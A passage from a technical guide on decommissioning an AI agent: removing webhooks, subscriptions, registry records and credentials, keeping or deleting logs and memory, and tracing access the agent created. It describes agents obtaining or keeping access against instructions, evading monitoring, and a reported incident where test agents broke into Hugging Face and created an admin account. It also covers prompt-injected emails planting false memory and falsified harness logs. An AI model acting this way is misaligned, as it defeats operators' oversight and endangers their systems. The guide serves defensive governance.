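A pause also leaves the subscription in place. The app can try to resume it later, and notifications restart if the app has regained permission. If an administrator restores that permission a week later for an unrelated project, the old subscription could start sending data again, provided it hasn't expired.

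Microsoft's *Subscription lifetime changes for Outlook resources* (2019) announced that an Outlook subscription would end automatically when its creator's password changed or an administrator disabled the creator's account. This applies only to subscriptions created with a user's token, not to those an app created with its own. A background agent may well use its own token, so if the finance manager left and the company disabled their account, the invoice agent's subscription could continue.

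The harm also depends on what the messages contain. Microsoft's *Set up notifications for changes in resource data* distinguishes basic notifications, which identify the item that changed, from rich ones, which include its data. An agent that receives a basic notification about an email needs its token to read the email. If the company has revoked the token, the agent learns only that something happened and when.

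Microsoft's rich notifications include the content, so the agent doesn't need a token to get it. Microsoft encrypts the content with a public key that the app supplied, and anyone with the matching private key can read it. This may be why Microsoft limits rich Outlook subscriptions to one day and basic ones to seven. GitHub's messages can also include content. Its example of an event about an issue (a discussion of a bug or task) contains the issue's text.

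Forgotten subscriptions can also block new ones. Microsoft limits each organisation to 10,000 subscriptions across Teams and rejects any attempt to create more.

### When deletion needs the agent's own credential

The company may be unable to delete the subscription if it revokes the invoice agent's token first. According to Microsoft, a program needs a valid token with permission for the data a Microsoft Graph subscription covers in order to delete that subscription. For Outlook messages, the program needs at least basic permission to read mail.

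SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, also has its own interface for subscriptions, with a stricter rule for deleting them. Microsoft's *Delete a subscription* states that only the application that created a subscription can delete it. If the company has already removed that application, it can't delete the subscription through this interface.

Administrators may be able to see a Graph subscription that they can't delete. Microsoft lets a Global Administrator with a particular permission list every subscription in the organisation, including those created by other apps. In *graph api*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Ingo2021atMS (2021) reported that the list appeared as expected, but opening another app's subscription failed with an "access is denied" error. Updating and deleting reportedly worked only for the administrator's own subscriptions. A Microsoft employee replied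 by repeating the rules for listing subscriptions, which didn't answer the question.

That report is five years old, and Microsoft may have changed the system since. But Microsoft's deletion instructions still don't describe a way for administrators to delete other apps' subscriptions, so a company shouldn't count on one.

The safest approach is therefore to delete such subscriptions while the agent's credential still works. But Microsoft advises apps to create a new subscription if the old one disappears, so the agent's software might undo the deletion a minute later if it is still running. Somebody has to stop the software that renews subscriptions, use its credential to delete them, and then revoke the credential.

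If a thief has the invoice agent's token, the company should revoke it immediately, even if this leaves a subscription behind, because stopping the theft matters more than removing the subscription. The company can then use the administrator's list to find the subscription's address and expiry date. A OneDrive subscription that the agent renewed just before losing access could remain for up to 29 days and 9 hours.

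The company could also restore the application's permission long enough to delete the subscription. This is risky, since notifications might resume and someone who stole the application's credentials might regain access. It would be better to replace those credentials first and use the restored permission from a program that only deletes subscriptions.

GitHub's repository webhooks don't cause this problem, because an administrator can delete them without the agent's help. The company should therefore check each service's rule before revoking anything, rather than use the same order everywhere.

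### Closing the old address

To retire both ends of a webhook, the company can take these steps:

1. List the subscriptions at every service that might call the agent, and the triggers on the platform that runs it.
2. Delete each subscription at the service that sends the messages.
3. Replace the secret with which the sender signs its messages, or delete it if nothing else uses it.
4. Refuse any calls that still arrive at the old address.
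5. Keep control of the address and its domain until all the senders have stopped.

The two lists in step 1 rarely match perfectly. The agent's platform may show a trigger without showing who calls it, while each sending service shows only its own subscriptions. A call to the old address after the company thinks it has deleted everything reveals a sender it missed. Microsoft's list is particularly useful because it gives each subscription's application, creator, address and expiry date.

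For step 2, GitHub lets an administrator either deactivate a webhook, which stops its messages but allows reactivation later, or delete it permanently. Deactivation is useful when nobody is sure whether something depends on the webhook, but somebody must come back to delete it so that it isn't left inactive and forgotten.

The company can check GitHub's list of past deliveries, which shows when GitHub sent each message and whether the receiving server accepted it. It should save this list before deleting the webhook, because the list belongs to the webhook. A message that arrives after the deletion doesn't always mean the deletion failed. Microsoft states that a notification about a OneDrive file can arrive up to an hour after the change, so one already on its way might conceivably arrive after the company deletes the subscription.

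The secret in step 3 lets the receiver check who sent a message. GitHub uses the secret to calculate a code from the message's content, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Microsoft Graph can instead include a fixed value in every notification, which the receiver compares with the value it expects.

After the company replaces the secret at the receiver, the receiver rejects messages that depend on the old one. In the HubSpot case, calls for the deleted app failed this check because the developer's new app used a different secret. Replacing the secret also protects against someone who has stolen the old one or resends an old message. If several webhooks share the secret, the company has to update the others too, or the receiver will reject their messages.

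An administrator can easily remove a webhook's secret by accident. When a GitHub repository webhook is updated, GitHub removes its secret unless the update includes the existing secret or a new one. A script that changes only the webhook's list of events could therefore turn a signed webhook into an unsigned one. GitHub's separate command for changing individual settings avoids this.

The refusal in step 4 should come from a gateway or web server, before the agent starts. The server can reply with status code 410 ("Gone"), meaning the address no longer exists and won't return. Some senders treat this as a request to delete the subscription. The GitLab feature request proposed this behaviour and gave Trello, a project-management service, as an example. Other senders may ignore the code and keep trying.

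Refusing a request doesn't keep its data private. The accounting system includes the invoice in the request, so the old server has already received it by the time it replies "Gone". The server should discard the data without saving it, and the company still needs to get the subscription deleted.

### Abandoned addresses

Control of the domain matters because a subscription sends data to an address regardless of who owns it. If the company lets the domain expire and someone else registers it, the new owner will receive the accounting system's messages. The same can happen on a shared hosting platform if another customer can claim a name in the address once the company gives it up.

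Encryption in transit doesn't stop messages from reaching a domain's new owner, who can obtain a valid certificate for it, so the sender will connect as usual. The new owner still couldn't read the content of a rich Microsoft notification without the agent's private key. A GitHub webhook has no such layer, so the new owner could read everything in its messages.

It is hard to know when the last sender has stopped. A Microsoft Graph subscription that nobody can renew expires after 30 days at most. A GitHub webhook has no such limit, so it may still be active even if the address has received nothing for months. If it reports a yearly event, such as the creation of an annual budget file, it could send nothing for eleven months and then send the file's details.

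The company should therefore keep the domain until it has confirmed the deletion with every sender it knows about, and then for at least as long as the rarest event might take to recur. If there's any doubt, it should renew the domain for another year, which usually costs much less than dealing with a leak. A company that uses one long-lived domain for all its agents can avoid this decision, because it can close one agent's address without giving up the domain.

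A2A can create such subscriptions too, because a client can give another agent an address for updates about a long task. If the invoice agent asked a supplier's agent for updates, the supplier's system has the address. The manager's company must ask the supplier to remove the address, or cancel the updates through the protocol while the company still has the access to do so.

### Records that direct others to the agent

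Other systems may still hold capability metadata about the agent after every webhook is removed. These records matter only because people and programs act on them, so the effect of removing one depends on who reads it and whether they keep copies.

| Record | Who reads it | When old copies disappear | What can go wrong if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Other agents and client programs | When the reader next fetches the card | They keep sending work to the agent |
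| MCP registry entry | People and programs looking for tools, and other catalogues | When each reader or catalogue updates its copy | Someone connects to an abandoned server |
| OAuth client registration | The issuer | When the issuer's own servers have all updated | The issuer gives a retired client a new grant |
| Published key | Services that check the agent's signatures | When each service reloads the key | A stolen private key still identifies its holder as the agent |
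| Access-list entry | The service or gateway that controls access | When the service reloads the list | A new agent with the old name gets the old access |

An agent card is a file that lists an A2A agent's name, its address, the tasks it can perform and the kinds of credential it accepts. Suppose a supplier's agent fetches the invoice agent's card once a day. If the company deletes the card at 09:00 on Monday, the supplier's agent could keep using its copy until 09:00 on Tuesday. During that time, it may send questions about invoices to an agent that no longer exists.

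The company should first refuse requests at the address, because that works at once, even for readers with an old copy of the card. It should then remove the card. If it gave up the address instead, the supplier's agent might send its questions to whoever took the address over. A digital signature on the card wouldn't help much, because it shows who issued the card, not whether the card is still current.

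An MCP registry lists tool servers rather than agents. If the company built a server for the invoice agent and published it, other people may find the server through its registry entry, so the company should check whether anyone else uses it before removing the entry. It should also look for copies of the entry in other catalogues, which may remain after the original is removed.

If the company deletes the entry and the registry lets someone else claim its name, programs that remember only the name might connect to the new owner's server and trust it as they trusted the old one.

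A retired agent that requests tokens on its own behalf can get new ones if its OAuth client registration still works. If the agent acts for users instead, an employee who finds an old "connect" link could consent again, and the issuer would create a new grant. The issuer would then send the grant's authorization code to an address in the registration. If that address now belongs to someone else, they could receive the code.

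The company may struggle to identify the right registration. MCP has relied on dynamic registration, in which client software registers itself with the issuer. South calls dynamic registration a critical security flaw when it is open to the public, because it creates many anonymous clients. An issuer might have hundreds of entries with similar names and no owners. The company can narrow them down by checking which client IDs appear in the invoice agent's grants.

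If registration is open, a deleted client can register again and get a new client ID. It would still need a user's consent to access that user's data. The company should require an administrator's approval for new clients, or accept only those on an approved list. Deleting a registration may also leave existing tokens working, particularly self-contained ones, so the company should revoke the grants too.

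When an agent proves its identity with a digital signature, it signs with a private key, and other services check the signature with a public key that they download from a known address. As with an agent card, a service that keeps a copy of the public key may keep using it for a while after the company removes the original. Some services may use a key that someone copied into their settings by hand, which will stay there until someone removes it.

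Deleting the agent's private key is quicker than removing its public key, but it only works if no one else has a copy. Before removing the public key, the company should check that its other agents don't use the same key pair. It may also want to keep a copy of the public key somewhere that services don't use for sign-in, so auditors can verify the agent's old signatures.

Access lists are probably the easiest records to overlook, because each service keeps its own and nobody may have noted which ones include the agent. If a leftover entry identifies the agent as "invoice-agent" and the company later reuses that name for an agent with a different purpose, the new agent will have access that nobody approved. An entry based on a network address carries the same risk, since a cloud provider may give the address to another customer.

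### Deleting a record or marking it as retired

The company can delete these records or replace them with a permanent entry stating that the agent is retired. Programmers often call such an entry a tombstone. The invoice agent's tombstone might contain the agent's name, identifier and retirement date, and a contact for questions.

Deletion is simpler and leaves less information in public, but it may free the name for somebody else. It can also be ambiguous to other systems. If the supplier's agent looks for the card and gets a "not found" error, the company might have retired the agent, moved the card or had a brief fault on its web server. The supplier's software might reasonably keep using its old copy until the card returns.

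A retired entry prevents both problems if the registry reserves the name and other systems check the status. An old program might ignore the status and still try to use the agent, so the entry shouldn't include a working address, a usable key or any permissions.

The drawback is that somebody has to maintain the entry. If it sits on the agent's own domain, it disappears when the company gives up the domain, and the next owner can publish a new card under the same name. A registry run by another organisation might close or change its rules. Retired entries also accumulate, which matters to a company that creates thousands of agents for jobs lasting a few minutes each.

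Permanent identifiers solve part of the problem with less work. Suppose the company gives every agent a long random identifier that it never reuses, and access lists refer to that identifier rather than to the agent's name. The company can then delete the old entries safely, because a new "invoice-agent" would have a different identifier and wouldn't inherit anything from the old one. This doesn't protect people or programs that search for an agent by name.

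Whether to keep a retired entry or delete it should therefore depend on how others find the agent. A retired entry is worth keeping if outside organisations know the agent by name, especially if they might keep its card or recommend it to other agents. For a short-lived internal agent with a unique identifier, deleting the public records and keeping one private line in the company's own register is usually enough. In both cases, the company should delete the entries that grant access, such as those in access lists. If an issuer or registry can only deactivate a record, as with a GitHub app's webhook, the company should also control who can reactivate it.

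## What to keep and what to delete from logs and agent memory

After the company removes the invoice agent's tokens, webhooks and public records, it still has the agent's logs and saved memory. If an auditor asks next year who approved a payment, the logs may be the only evidence. But they may also contain suppliers' bank details and a working password that the agent read from a file, and the vendor that ran the agent may still be able to open the logs.

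Secrets often end up in files that agents read. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. The figure covers configuration files, not logs, but an agent that opens such a file may copy the secret into the record of its work.

### Five kinds of record

The company can delete some kinds of record much sooner than others. Authorisation events are the issuer's and gateway's records of grants, tokens, refusals and revocations. Tool-call records describe what the agent asked a tool to do and what happened. A full transcript contains everything the model received and wrote, including whole documents. Saved memory is what the agent stored for later use. Outside monitoring services, which developers use to find faults, may hold copies of any of these.

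The periods in this table are suggestions, and a legal duty or an investigation can lengthen them.

| Record | Keep | Redact | Who loses access | When to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation events | The eight fields in the next table | Tokens and keys | The agent and its vendor | When no audit or dispute is likely to need them |
| Tool-call records | The action, its important details and the result | Credentials, message text, unneeded personal data | The agent, its vendor and the former project team | Together with the matching authorisation events |
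| Full transcripts | Passages that explain an incident or a disputed action | Credentials and personal data in those passages | Everyone except named investigators | After about 30 days |
| Saved memory | A frozen copy and a record of its sources | Credentials | The agent, its successor and its vendor | After a review, within about 30 days |
| Monitoring copies | Only what the company's own records lack | The same items, preferably before upload | The agent's upload key and everyone who could view its data | As soon as the company has exported what it needs |

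Transcripts are the best evidence of why an agent did something, since they include the text that prompted it. They are also the riskiest records to keep, because nobody can predict what an agent will read. A company that expects disputes about an agent's reasoning might keep them longer, but for most finished jobs the shorter records should be enough.

Copies of transcripts held by a monitoring service are easy to forget because deleting the original doesn't delete them. The company should ask the service how long it keeps backups, and revoke the keys for viewing data as well as the agent's key for uploading it. Help Net Security reports that leaks of credentials for model-monitoring platforms grew in 2025. Depending on its permissions, a single leaked key might expose the transcripts of every agent the company monitors.

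If the vendor holds the only logs, the company should export them before ending the vendor's access or the contract. The agent should never be able to change or delete its logs, and it has no reason to read them after retirement.

### What an authorisation record needs

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum contents for an agent's audit records. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a newer version. The fields below cover most of the original draft's list and add the grant, the delegation path and the result.

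| Field | What the invoice agent's record might contain |
|---|---|
| Principal | The finance manager's account |
| Agent | The agent's permanent identifier and version |
| Grant | The number of the grant that the manager approved |
| Delegation path | Manager, invoice agent, purchase-order agent |
| Action | Pay €4,200 to supplier 318 for invoice 7705 |
| Time | When the service accepted the request and when it acted |
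| Result | Refused, accepted, completed or unknown |
| Revocation event | Who withdrew the authority, when and why |

Each record also needs a shared reference number, so that an investigator can match the issuer's entry to the payment service's entry for the same request.

The action field needs enough detail to identify the action's effect. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the newer IETF draft requires a record of the requested action but not of details such as its recipient. If the log contains only "payment sent", nobody can tell from it whether the manager approved paying that amount to that supplier.

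A click on "confirm" is weaker evidence than a grant. In a hypothetical case that Zhao uses for teaching, an agent emails a document to an outside address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The company's policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and the issuer's complete log contains no such grant. The email therefore broke the policy, even though the agent's log shows a confirmation under the user's account.

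*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, would tie approvals more closely to requests. One signed record would specify the exact request before the agent sends it, and a second would identify the request it actually sent. An investigator could then see whether the amount changed in between.

The company should keep its records of a grant and of the action taken under it for the same period. In another of Zhao's examples, the issuer has lost an hour of its log, so an auditor can't tell whether an email from that hour had a grant. Deleting grants early would cause the same problem. If the company kept payment records for two years but grant records for only one, it couldn't show in the second year whether a payment had been approved.

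### Keeping credentials and personal data out of logs

Services should log a token's identifier or hash, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend, so that they can identify the token without storing it. A hash is a short value computed from data. The same token always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly recover a long random token from its hash.

Hashing doesn't work as well for bank account numbers or email addresses, because somebody could hash every plausible value and look for a match. A random reference is safer, with the real value in a separate table that the company can delete later.

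If a working credential gets into a log, the company should revoke it before editing the log. Masking it in the log, like deleting a key from code, leaves the copies in backups and monitoring services usable. The credential may belong to someone other than the agent. The Drift intruder searched customers' exported records for passwords, and an intruder would have the same reason to search old transcripts.

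### What chained hashes can show

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to a log. Each entry's hash depends on the entry's contents and on the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, *h*ₙ is its hash, and H is the hash function. If someone changes the amount in entry 3, the stored hash no longer matches the entry. If they replace that hash, they break the link to entry 4, so they have to recalculate every later hash too.

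Someone with full control of a hash-chained log can rewrite all of it or cut off the last few entries, and the chain will still check out. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, notes that a rewrite of an entire audit database is detectable only if an outside party holds the latest hash. Append-only logs, which let people add entries but not edit old ones, have a similar limit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs such a log on its own systems, others still have to trust the operator.

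Personal data complicates this, because deleting a name from an old entry would normally break the chain. Kodathala's system encrypts sensitive contents and can clear them later without deleting the entry. This can work if the chain covers a hash of the encrypted contents rather than the contents themselves. The company can then erase a supplier's details in March and still verify in June that nobody has altered the remaining fields.

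A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, the software that calls tools for the model and records the run. In 14 runs they made the harness leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model hadn't produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the records were already false when the harness hashed them.

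Ordinary software can leave gaps in logs too. The unmodified SWE-agent harness omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The harness had rejected those calls, so the records were missing attempts rather than completed actions. Those attempts may still matter when a company is deciding whether to trust the agent again.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a better record. Dai and colleagues made one change in a copy of each of 115 records. One language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

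A second record made outside the harness helped much more. By comparing the two records, the researchers detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used coding tasks in a sandbox where the second record covered all traffic with the model. A company's gateway may capture less. In Kodathala's tests, agents whose built-in tools remained enabled carried out sensitive actions without consulting the gateway.

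Zhao gives a general argument for having a second record. Even if every action in the agent's own log has a grant, the agent could have taken another action without a grant and not recorded it. No check of that log alone can therefore confirm that every action was authorised. For the invoice agent, the company should keep the payment service's log as well as the agent's, including entries from after the revocation.

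### What a successor inherits

If the company gives the invoice agent's saved memory to a replacement, the new agent may inherit the old one's problems. The memory could contain a password that still works, or a note that the manager doesn't need to approve payments under €5,000, which was true only last quarter. It could also contain something an outsider planted, such as false bank details for a supplier, which the old agent saved after reading a fraudulent email.

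*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, explains that information can have no effect for a long time and then affect decisions when an agent retrieves it again. The information doesn't have to be malicious, since a note that was accurate for one task may become unsafe when an agent applies it more widely, as with the €5,000 rule.

Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent may have already used its contents elsewhere. If the false bank details went into a summary of suppliers, and the agent used that summary to write a payment routine, the routine will still contain them after the note is deleted. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair such derived material, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. They point out that one successful attempt is enough to demonstrate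 an attack, but a repair has to cover every place where the information might be used again.

This is the main reason to quarantine memory before deleting it. If the company erases everything on the last day, it can no longer trace the false details to the email, or find out which other agents received them. It could handle the memory like this:

1. Copy the memory to storage that no agent can search, and disconnect the original from the old agent and its successor.
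2. For each entry, record when the agent wrote it, during which task and from what source. List any summaries, routines or shared files made from it.
3. Revoke every credential in the memory.
4. Let a person choose what the successor needs, and check those entries against current sources.
5. Delete the rest on a fixed date, including search indexes and backups, unless an investigation still needs it.

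The source in step 2 should be the original one. The invoice agent may itself have written the note about the bank details, but the information came from an email. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of content separately from the path of authority, because the manager's valid grant to the agent doesn't make a stranger's email trustworthy.

Someone has to review quarantined memory, and until they do, the company keeps personal data and perhaps trade secrets in one more place, so immediate deletion is usually better for an agent that ran for ten minutes and passed nothing on. The case for quarantine is strongest when an agent worked for months, read messages from outsiders or will have a successor.

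A successor can benefit from the old agent's experience without getting its whole memory. The manager could pass on the layout of each supplier's invoices and have the new agent fetch bank details from the approved supplier database. If the company used the old agent's transcripts to train a model, deleting the memory won't change that model, so the list in step 2 should include the model.

### The EU's minimum and the GDPR's limit

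The EU AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs, while the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, limits how long organisations can keep personal data.

The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios, Article 19 requires providers, who develop the systems or market them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some.

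These duties don't apply yet. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. It didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. Most systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

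The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is. If a company starts using an applicant-ranking agent in January 2028 and retires it on 31 March, the company should keep the last day's logs until at least the end of September, because retiring the agent doesn't shorten the Act's retention period.

The GDPR sets no fixed number of months, but lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 26 limits the conflict between the two laws by allowing exceptions under other law, and mentions data-protection law in particular. The German data-protection site datenschutz notizen describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The six-month period isn't a general permission to keep everything for that long, and a company needs a reason to keep personal data for longer.

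The company can reduce the conflict by deciding what to record before the agent starts work. Article 26 covers logs that the system generates automatically, so a company whose high-risk agent saves full transcripts may have to keep them for six months, along with all the personal data in them. If the agent instead records only the eight fields and a few necessary details, the company has much less to protect. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question, so the company has to work out whether those fields are enough.

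The company also needs a way to pause automatic deletion. The amended Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order companies to retain data and documents for the AI systems it supervises directly. If an order arrives during a 30-day deletion schedule, somebody has to pause the schedule at the monitoring service too. The company should limit the pause to the records the order covers and restart deletion when the order ends.

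## Finding access that nobody recorded

So far the company has been removing tokens, webhooks and records it knew about. The invoice agent may also have created others during the quarter that nobody recorded.

An inventory made at approval lists the access the company gave the agent. If the agent has administrative rights in any system, it can create more access during ordinary work that the inventory doesn't show. For example, when a manager asks for a nightly report, the agent might create a separate account for the export, a key for that account and a schedule to run the export. Each step is reasonable, and the manager sees only that the report arrives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a forgotten service account with access to a customer database "a permanent unmonitored path to personal data".

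Help Net Security reports that in a 1Password survey, agents at about four in ten organisations could reach data they weren't approved to access. Some of those agents may have had overly broad permissions from the start, without creating any new access themselves. Either way, the inventory of approved access didn't match what the agents could reach.

Many companies regularly ask managers to confirm that their staff still need their access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that such reviews don't work for agents, because they rely on managers and employees to vouch for each person's access. That seems too strong, since an agent's sponsor could vouch for the agent's access, but a sponsor can only review access that has been recorded. Manual reviews also can't keep up with the growth in service accounts, keys and other non-human identities, according to a warning from the SANS Institute,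 a security training organisation, reported in ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. The same article says 76% of organisations in a 2026 SANS survey reported growing use of these identities.

### Following what the agent created

Suppose the accounting system's audit log contains the four entries below. The invoice agent took all four actions, but in August it was signed in with key 1, so the system recorded its actions under the export account's name.

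| Date | Account that acted | What it created |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | invoice-agent | An account called nightly-export |
| 2 July | invoice-agent | Key 1, which belongs to nightly-export |
| 14 August | nightly-export | Key 2, which belongs to an older account called dashboard |
| 14 August | nightly-export | A webhook that sends new invoices to the dashboard |

On 1 October, an administrator lists the credentials that belong to invoice-agent, revokes them and disables the account. The list leaves out both keys because they belong to other accounts. The export runs as usual that night, and anyone with a copy of key 1 can still use it to gain access.

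The administrator could instead search the log for everything that invoice-agent created. That would find nightly-export and key 1, but not key 2 or the webhook. The administrator has to search again for whatever nightly-export created, then for whatever anyone created with key 2, and stop only when a search finds nothing new. If *S*₀ is the set of the agent's own accounts and credentials, each round is:

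*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ created(*S*ₙ)

Here "created" means everything that any account or credential in the set made, and ∪ combines the two sets. The first round adds nightly-export and key 1, the second adds key 2 and the webhook, and the third adds nothing.

The search should also cover changes that widen existing access, such as adding an old account to an administrator group. Lu points out that other agents may have started their own work from the agent's saved instructions or shared memory, so the administrator may have to trace information as well as credentials.

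The administrator shouldn't delete everything on the resulting list without checking it first. The dashboard is older than the agent and may belong to another team. Somebody else may also have used key 1 for a legitimate purpose.

### Where to look, and what each source misses

Roy Katmor is the chief executive of Orchid Security, which sells software for finding unmanaged accounts. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, he recommends recording five things about each agent: its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, its effective authority and its behaviour while running. Effective authority is what the agent's credentials allow, which may be much more than its job requires. The approval should supply the owner and purpose, but the company has to collect the rest from its systems, and no single source is complete.

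| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved inventory | The access the company intended | Everything added since approval |
| Issuer's records | Grants, tokens and registered clients | API keys, local accounts and tokens from other issuers |
| Each service's own list | Accounts, keys and webhooks that exist now | Services nobody thought to check, and often who created an entry |
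| Creation events in audit logs | Which account created what, and when | Events older than the log, and who was using a shared account |
| Network traffic | Connections to services missing from the inventory | Unused credentials, and traffic between outside services |
| Secret scans | Copies of keys in code, settings and messages | Copies in places the scanner can't read |

The administrator should compare these sources and look into any differences. If a service lists a key that isn't in the approved inventory, somebody has to explain it. If the audit log shows that a key was created but the service no longer lists it, the agent may have created, used and deleted it. That key is harmless now, but anything created with it may still work.

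One source can sometimes make up for a gap in another. If the accounting system keeps its audit log for 90 days, the log on 1 October goes back only to 3 July, so the two entries from 2 July are gone. The administrator can still find nightly-export in the system's list of accounts, although nothing there connects it to the agent. The administrator can then use the August log entries to trace nightly-export to key 2 and the webhook.

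Network traffic can reveal a service that nobody knew the agent used. But if a vendor hosts the agent and the agent uses an online accounting system, the traffic between them may never cross the company's own network. A scan for stored credentials can find a key in a configuration file without showing which service the key gives access to.

Misuse may not be obvious even in a complete log. GitGuardian explains that the use of a valid credential looks like normal business, and cites a 2025 IBM report that breaches starting with stolen or compromised credentials can take up to 186 days to identify.

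#### Accounts local to one application

The accounting system may have its own list of users and passwords, separate from the company's central identity system. If the agent created the nightly-export account there, the central system has no record of it. An administrator who disables every account linked to the agent in the central system will leave nightly-export working.

Unrecorded accounts appear to be common. Katmor reports in SC Media that 67% of the non-human accounts in Orchid's data, which came from business applications in North America and Europe, were created directly inside applications, outside central oversight. The Hacker News' *Agent AI is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026), a contributed article about the same research, adds that 40% of all accounts, including people's, no longer had an authorised user.

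Katmor doesn't say how many companies the data covers, and Orchid's customers may not be typical. But even if the true share were half of Orchid's 67%, searching only the central system would miss about a third of non-human accounts.

The only reliable way to find a local account is to check the application itself. A company with hundreds of applications can't check them all at once, so Katmor suggests starting with those that hold sensitive data or allow high-impact actions. For the invoice agent, the company would check the accounting and payment systems first, then any other system where the agent had administrative rights.

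#### Shared credentials

If an agent uses a shared account, the administrator may find the access but be unable to tell whether the agent created it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% said their organisations' agents used a shared or generic service account, 31% said agents operated under a person's identity, and only 36% said agents had dedicated identities. These groups overlap because many organisations use more than one arrangement.

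Suppose the invoice agent shares an account with a payroll program and two scripts, and that account created 40 keys during the quarter. A search by creator returns all 40. The gateway's tool-call records might connect 12 of them to the agent. The other 28 probably belong to the payroll program or the scripts, but the agent could have created some of them without going through the gateway, so somebody has to find an owner for each of the 28.

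If the agent worked in the manager's own browser session, the log lists the manager as the creator of anything the agent made. The manager may be able to pick out keys they didn't create, but few people will remember every setting they changed three months ago. Giving each agent its own identity would avoid most of this work, though the company has to set it up before the agent starts.

### Three origins of hidden access

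A hidden key may be left over from legitimate work and forgotten. An attacker may have used influence over the agent to create it, or the agent may have obtained or kept access against its instructions. The same search can find the key in each case because the service records the same kind of event, but the company's response should depend on the reason.

For a by-product, the company can take a little time. It should find out who uses the key and whether they still need it. If the finance team wants to keep the nightly report, someone can take ownership of the export and replace key 1 with a narrower key. If nobody wants the report, the company can remove the export account and everything that supports it.

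The company should immediately disable any access that an attacker planted, even if that interrupts other work, and preserve the logs. It should assume that the attacker has copied every secret the agent could read. It also needs to find the email or document that influenced the agent, because another agent might read it. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. The survey doesn't show how many of those actions created new access.

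If the agent took the access against its instructions, the company should stop the agent before removing anything, because the agent might otherwise create a replacement. The company shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it created. Lu warns that a capable agent may change its behaviour if it notices someone monitoring it, so investigators should work where the agent can't see them. The company should also check other agents with the same model and similar tasks, since they may have done the same thing.

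In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Earlier that month, OpenAI had removed a shared credential and rebuilt the affected service. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that agents regained internet access two days later, and that one eventually created a new administrator account, which responders had to delete. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked the affected credentials and began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

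It can be hard to tell from a single log entry which of the three origins applies. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) notes that a credential lookup and an outgoing request can each look ordinary, and that a breach may be visible only in the full sequence of an agent's actions. Suppose the invoice agent created a key at 10:03. If the manager asked for a nightly report at 10:02, the key is probably a by-product. If instead the agent opened an email from an unknown sender at 10:02 and sent data to an unfamiliar address at 10:04, an attacker is a more likely explanation.

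An agent may give the same explanation for creating a key whether the request was legitimate or came from an attacker. Jason Meller, a vice-president at 1Password, told Help Net Security that an agent is often faithfully following a request that leads to something dangerous, rather than being tricked into disobeying its instructions. An agent could honestly record that it created a key "for the supplier report" when an attacker had requested that report, so the investigator has to trace the request to its source.

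If the company still can't tell where a key came from, perhaps because the transcript no longer exists, it should check whether the key supports an essential job such as payroll. It can then disable the key, if the service allows this, and see whether anyone reports a problem before deleting it, as with a webhook that may still be in use. A key that can make payments or create other accounts is dangerous enough to disable straight away.

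### Limiting what agents can create

The company could avoid much of this search by not letting agents create credentials. The invoice agent can match invoices against purchase orders without permission to create accounts or keys. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent's registration record state whether it may create further agents and which actions need a person's approval. The company could also record whether the agent may create keys, accounts, schedules and webhooks. If the agent may not create something, the company also has to remove that permission in each service, because the record doesn't stop the agent from creating anything.

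Such a ban won't suit every agent. One that sets up test servers may need to create an account for each server. Some services may bundle the right to create keys with other administrative rights that an agent needs. The Hacker News article also warns that an agent without access to a system may instead use a password it finds inside an application. The article gives no figures, but this risk is a good reason to remove exposed passwords when introducing a ban.

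An agent that needs new credentials could request them from a separate program, often called a broker. It might work like this:

1. The agent asks the broker for a key and states its purpose.
2. The broker checks that the agent's grant is still valid and allows such a key.
3. The broker creates the key and records its purpose, its owner and the grant it depends on.
4. The broker sets the key to expire no later than the grant.
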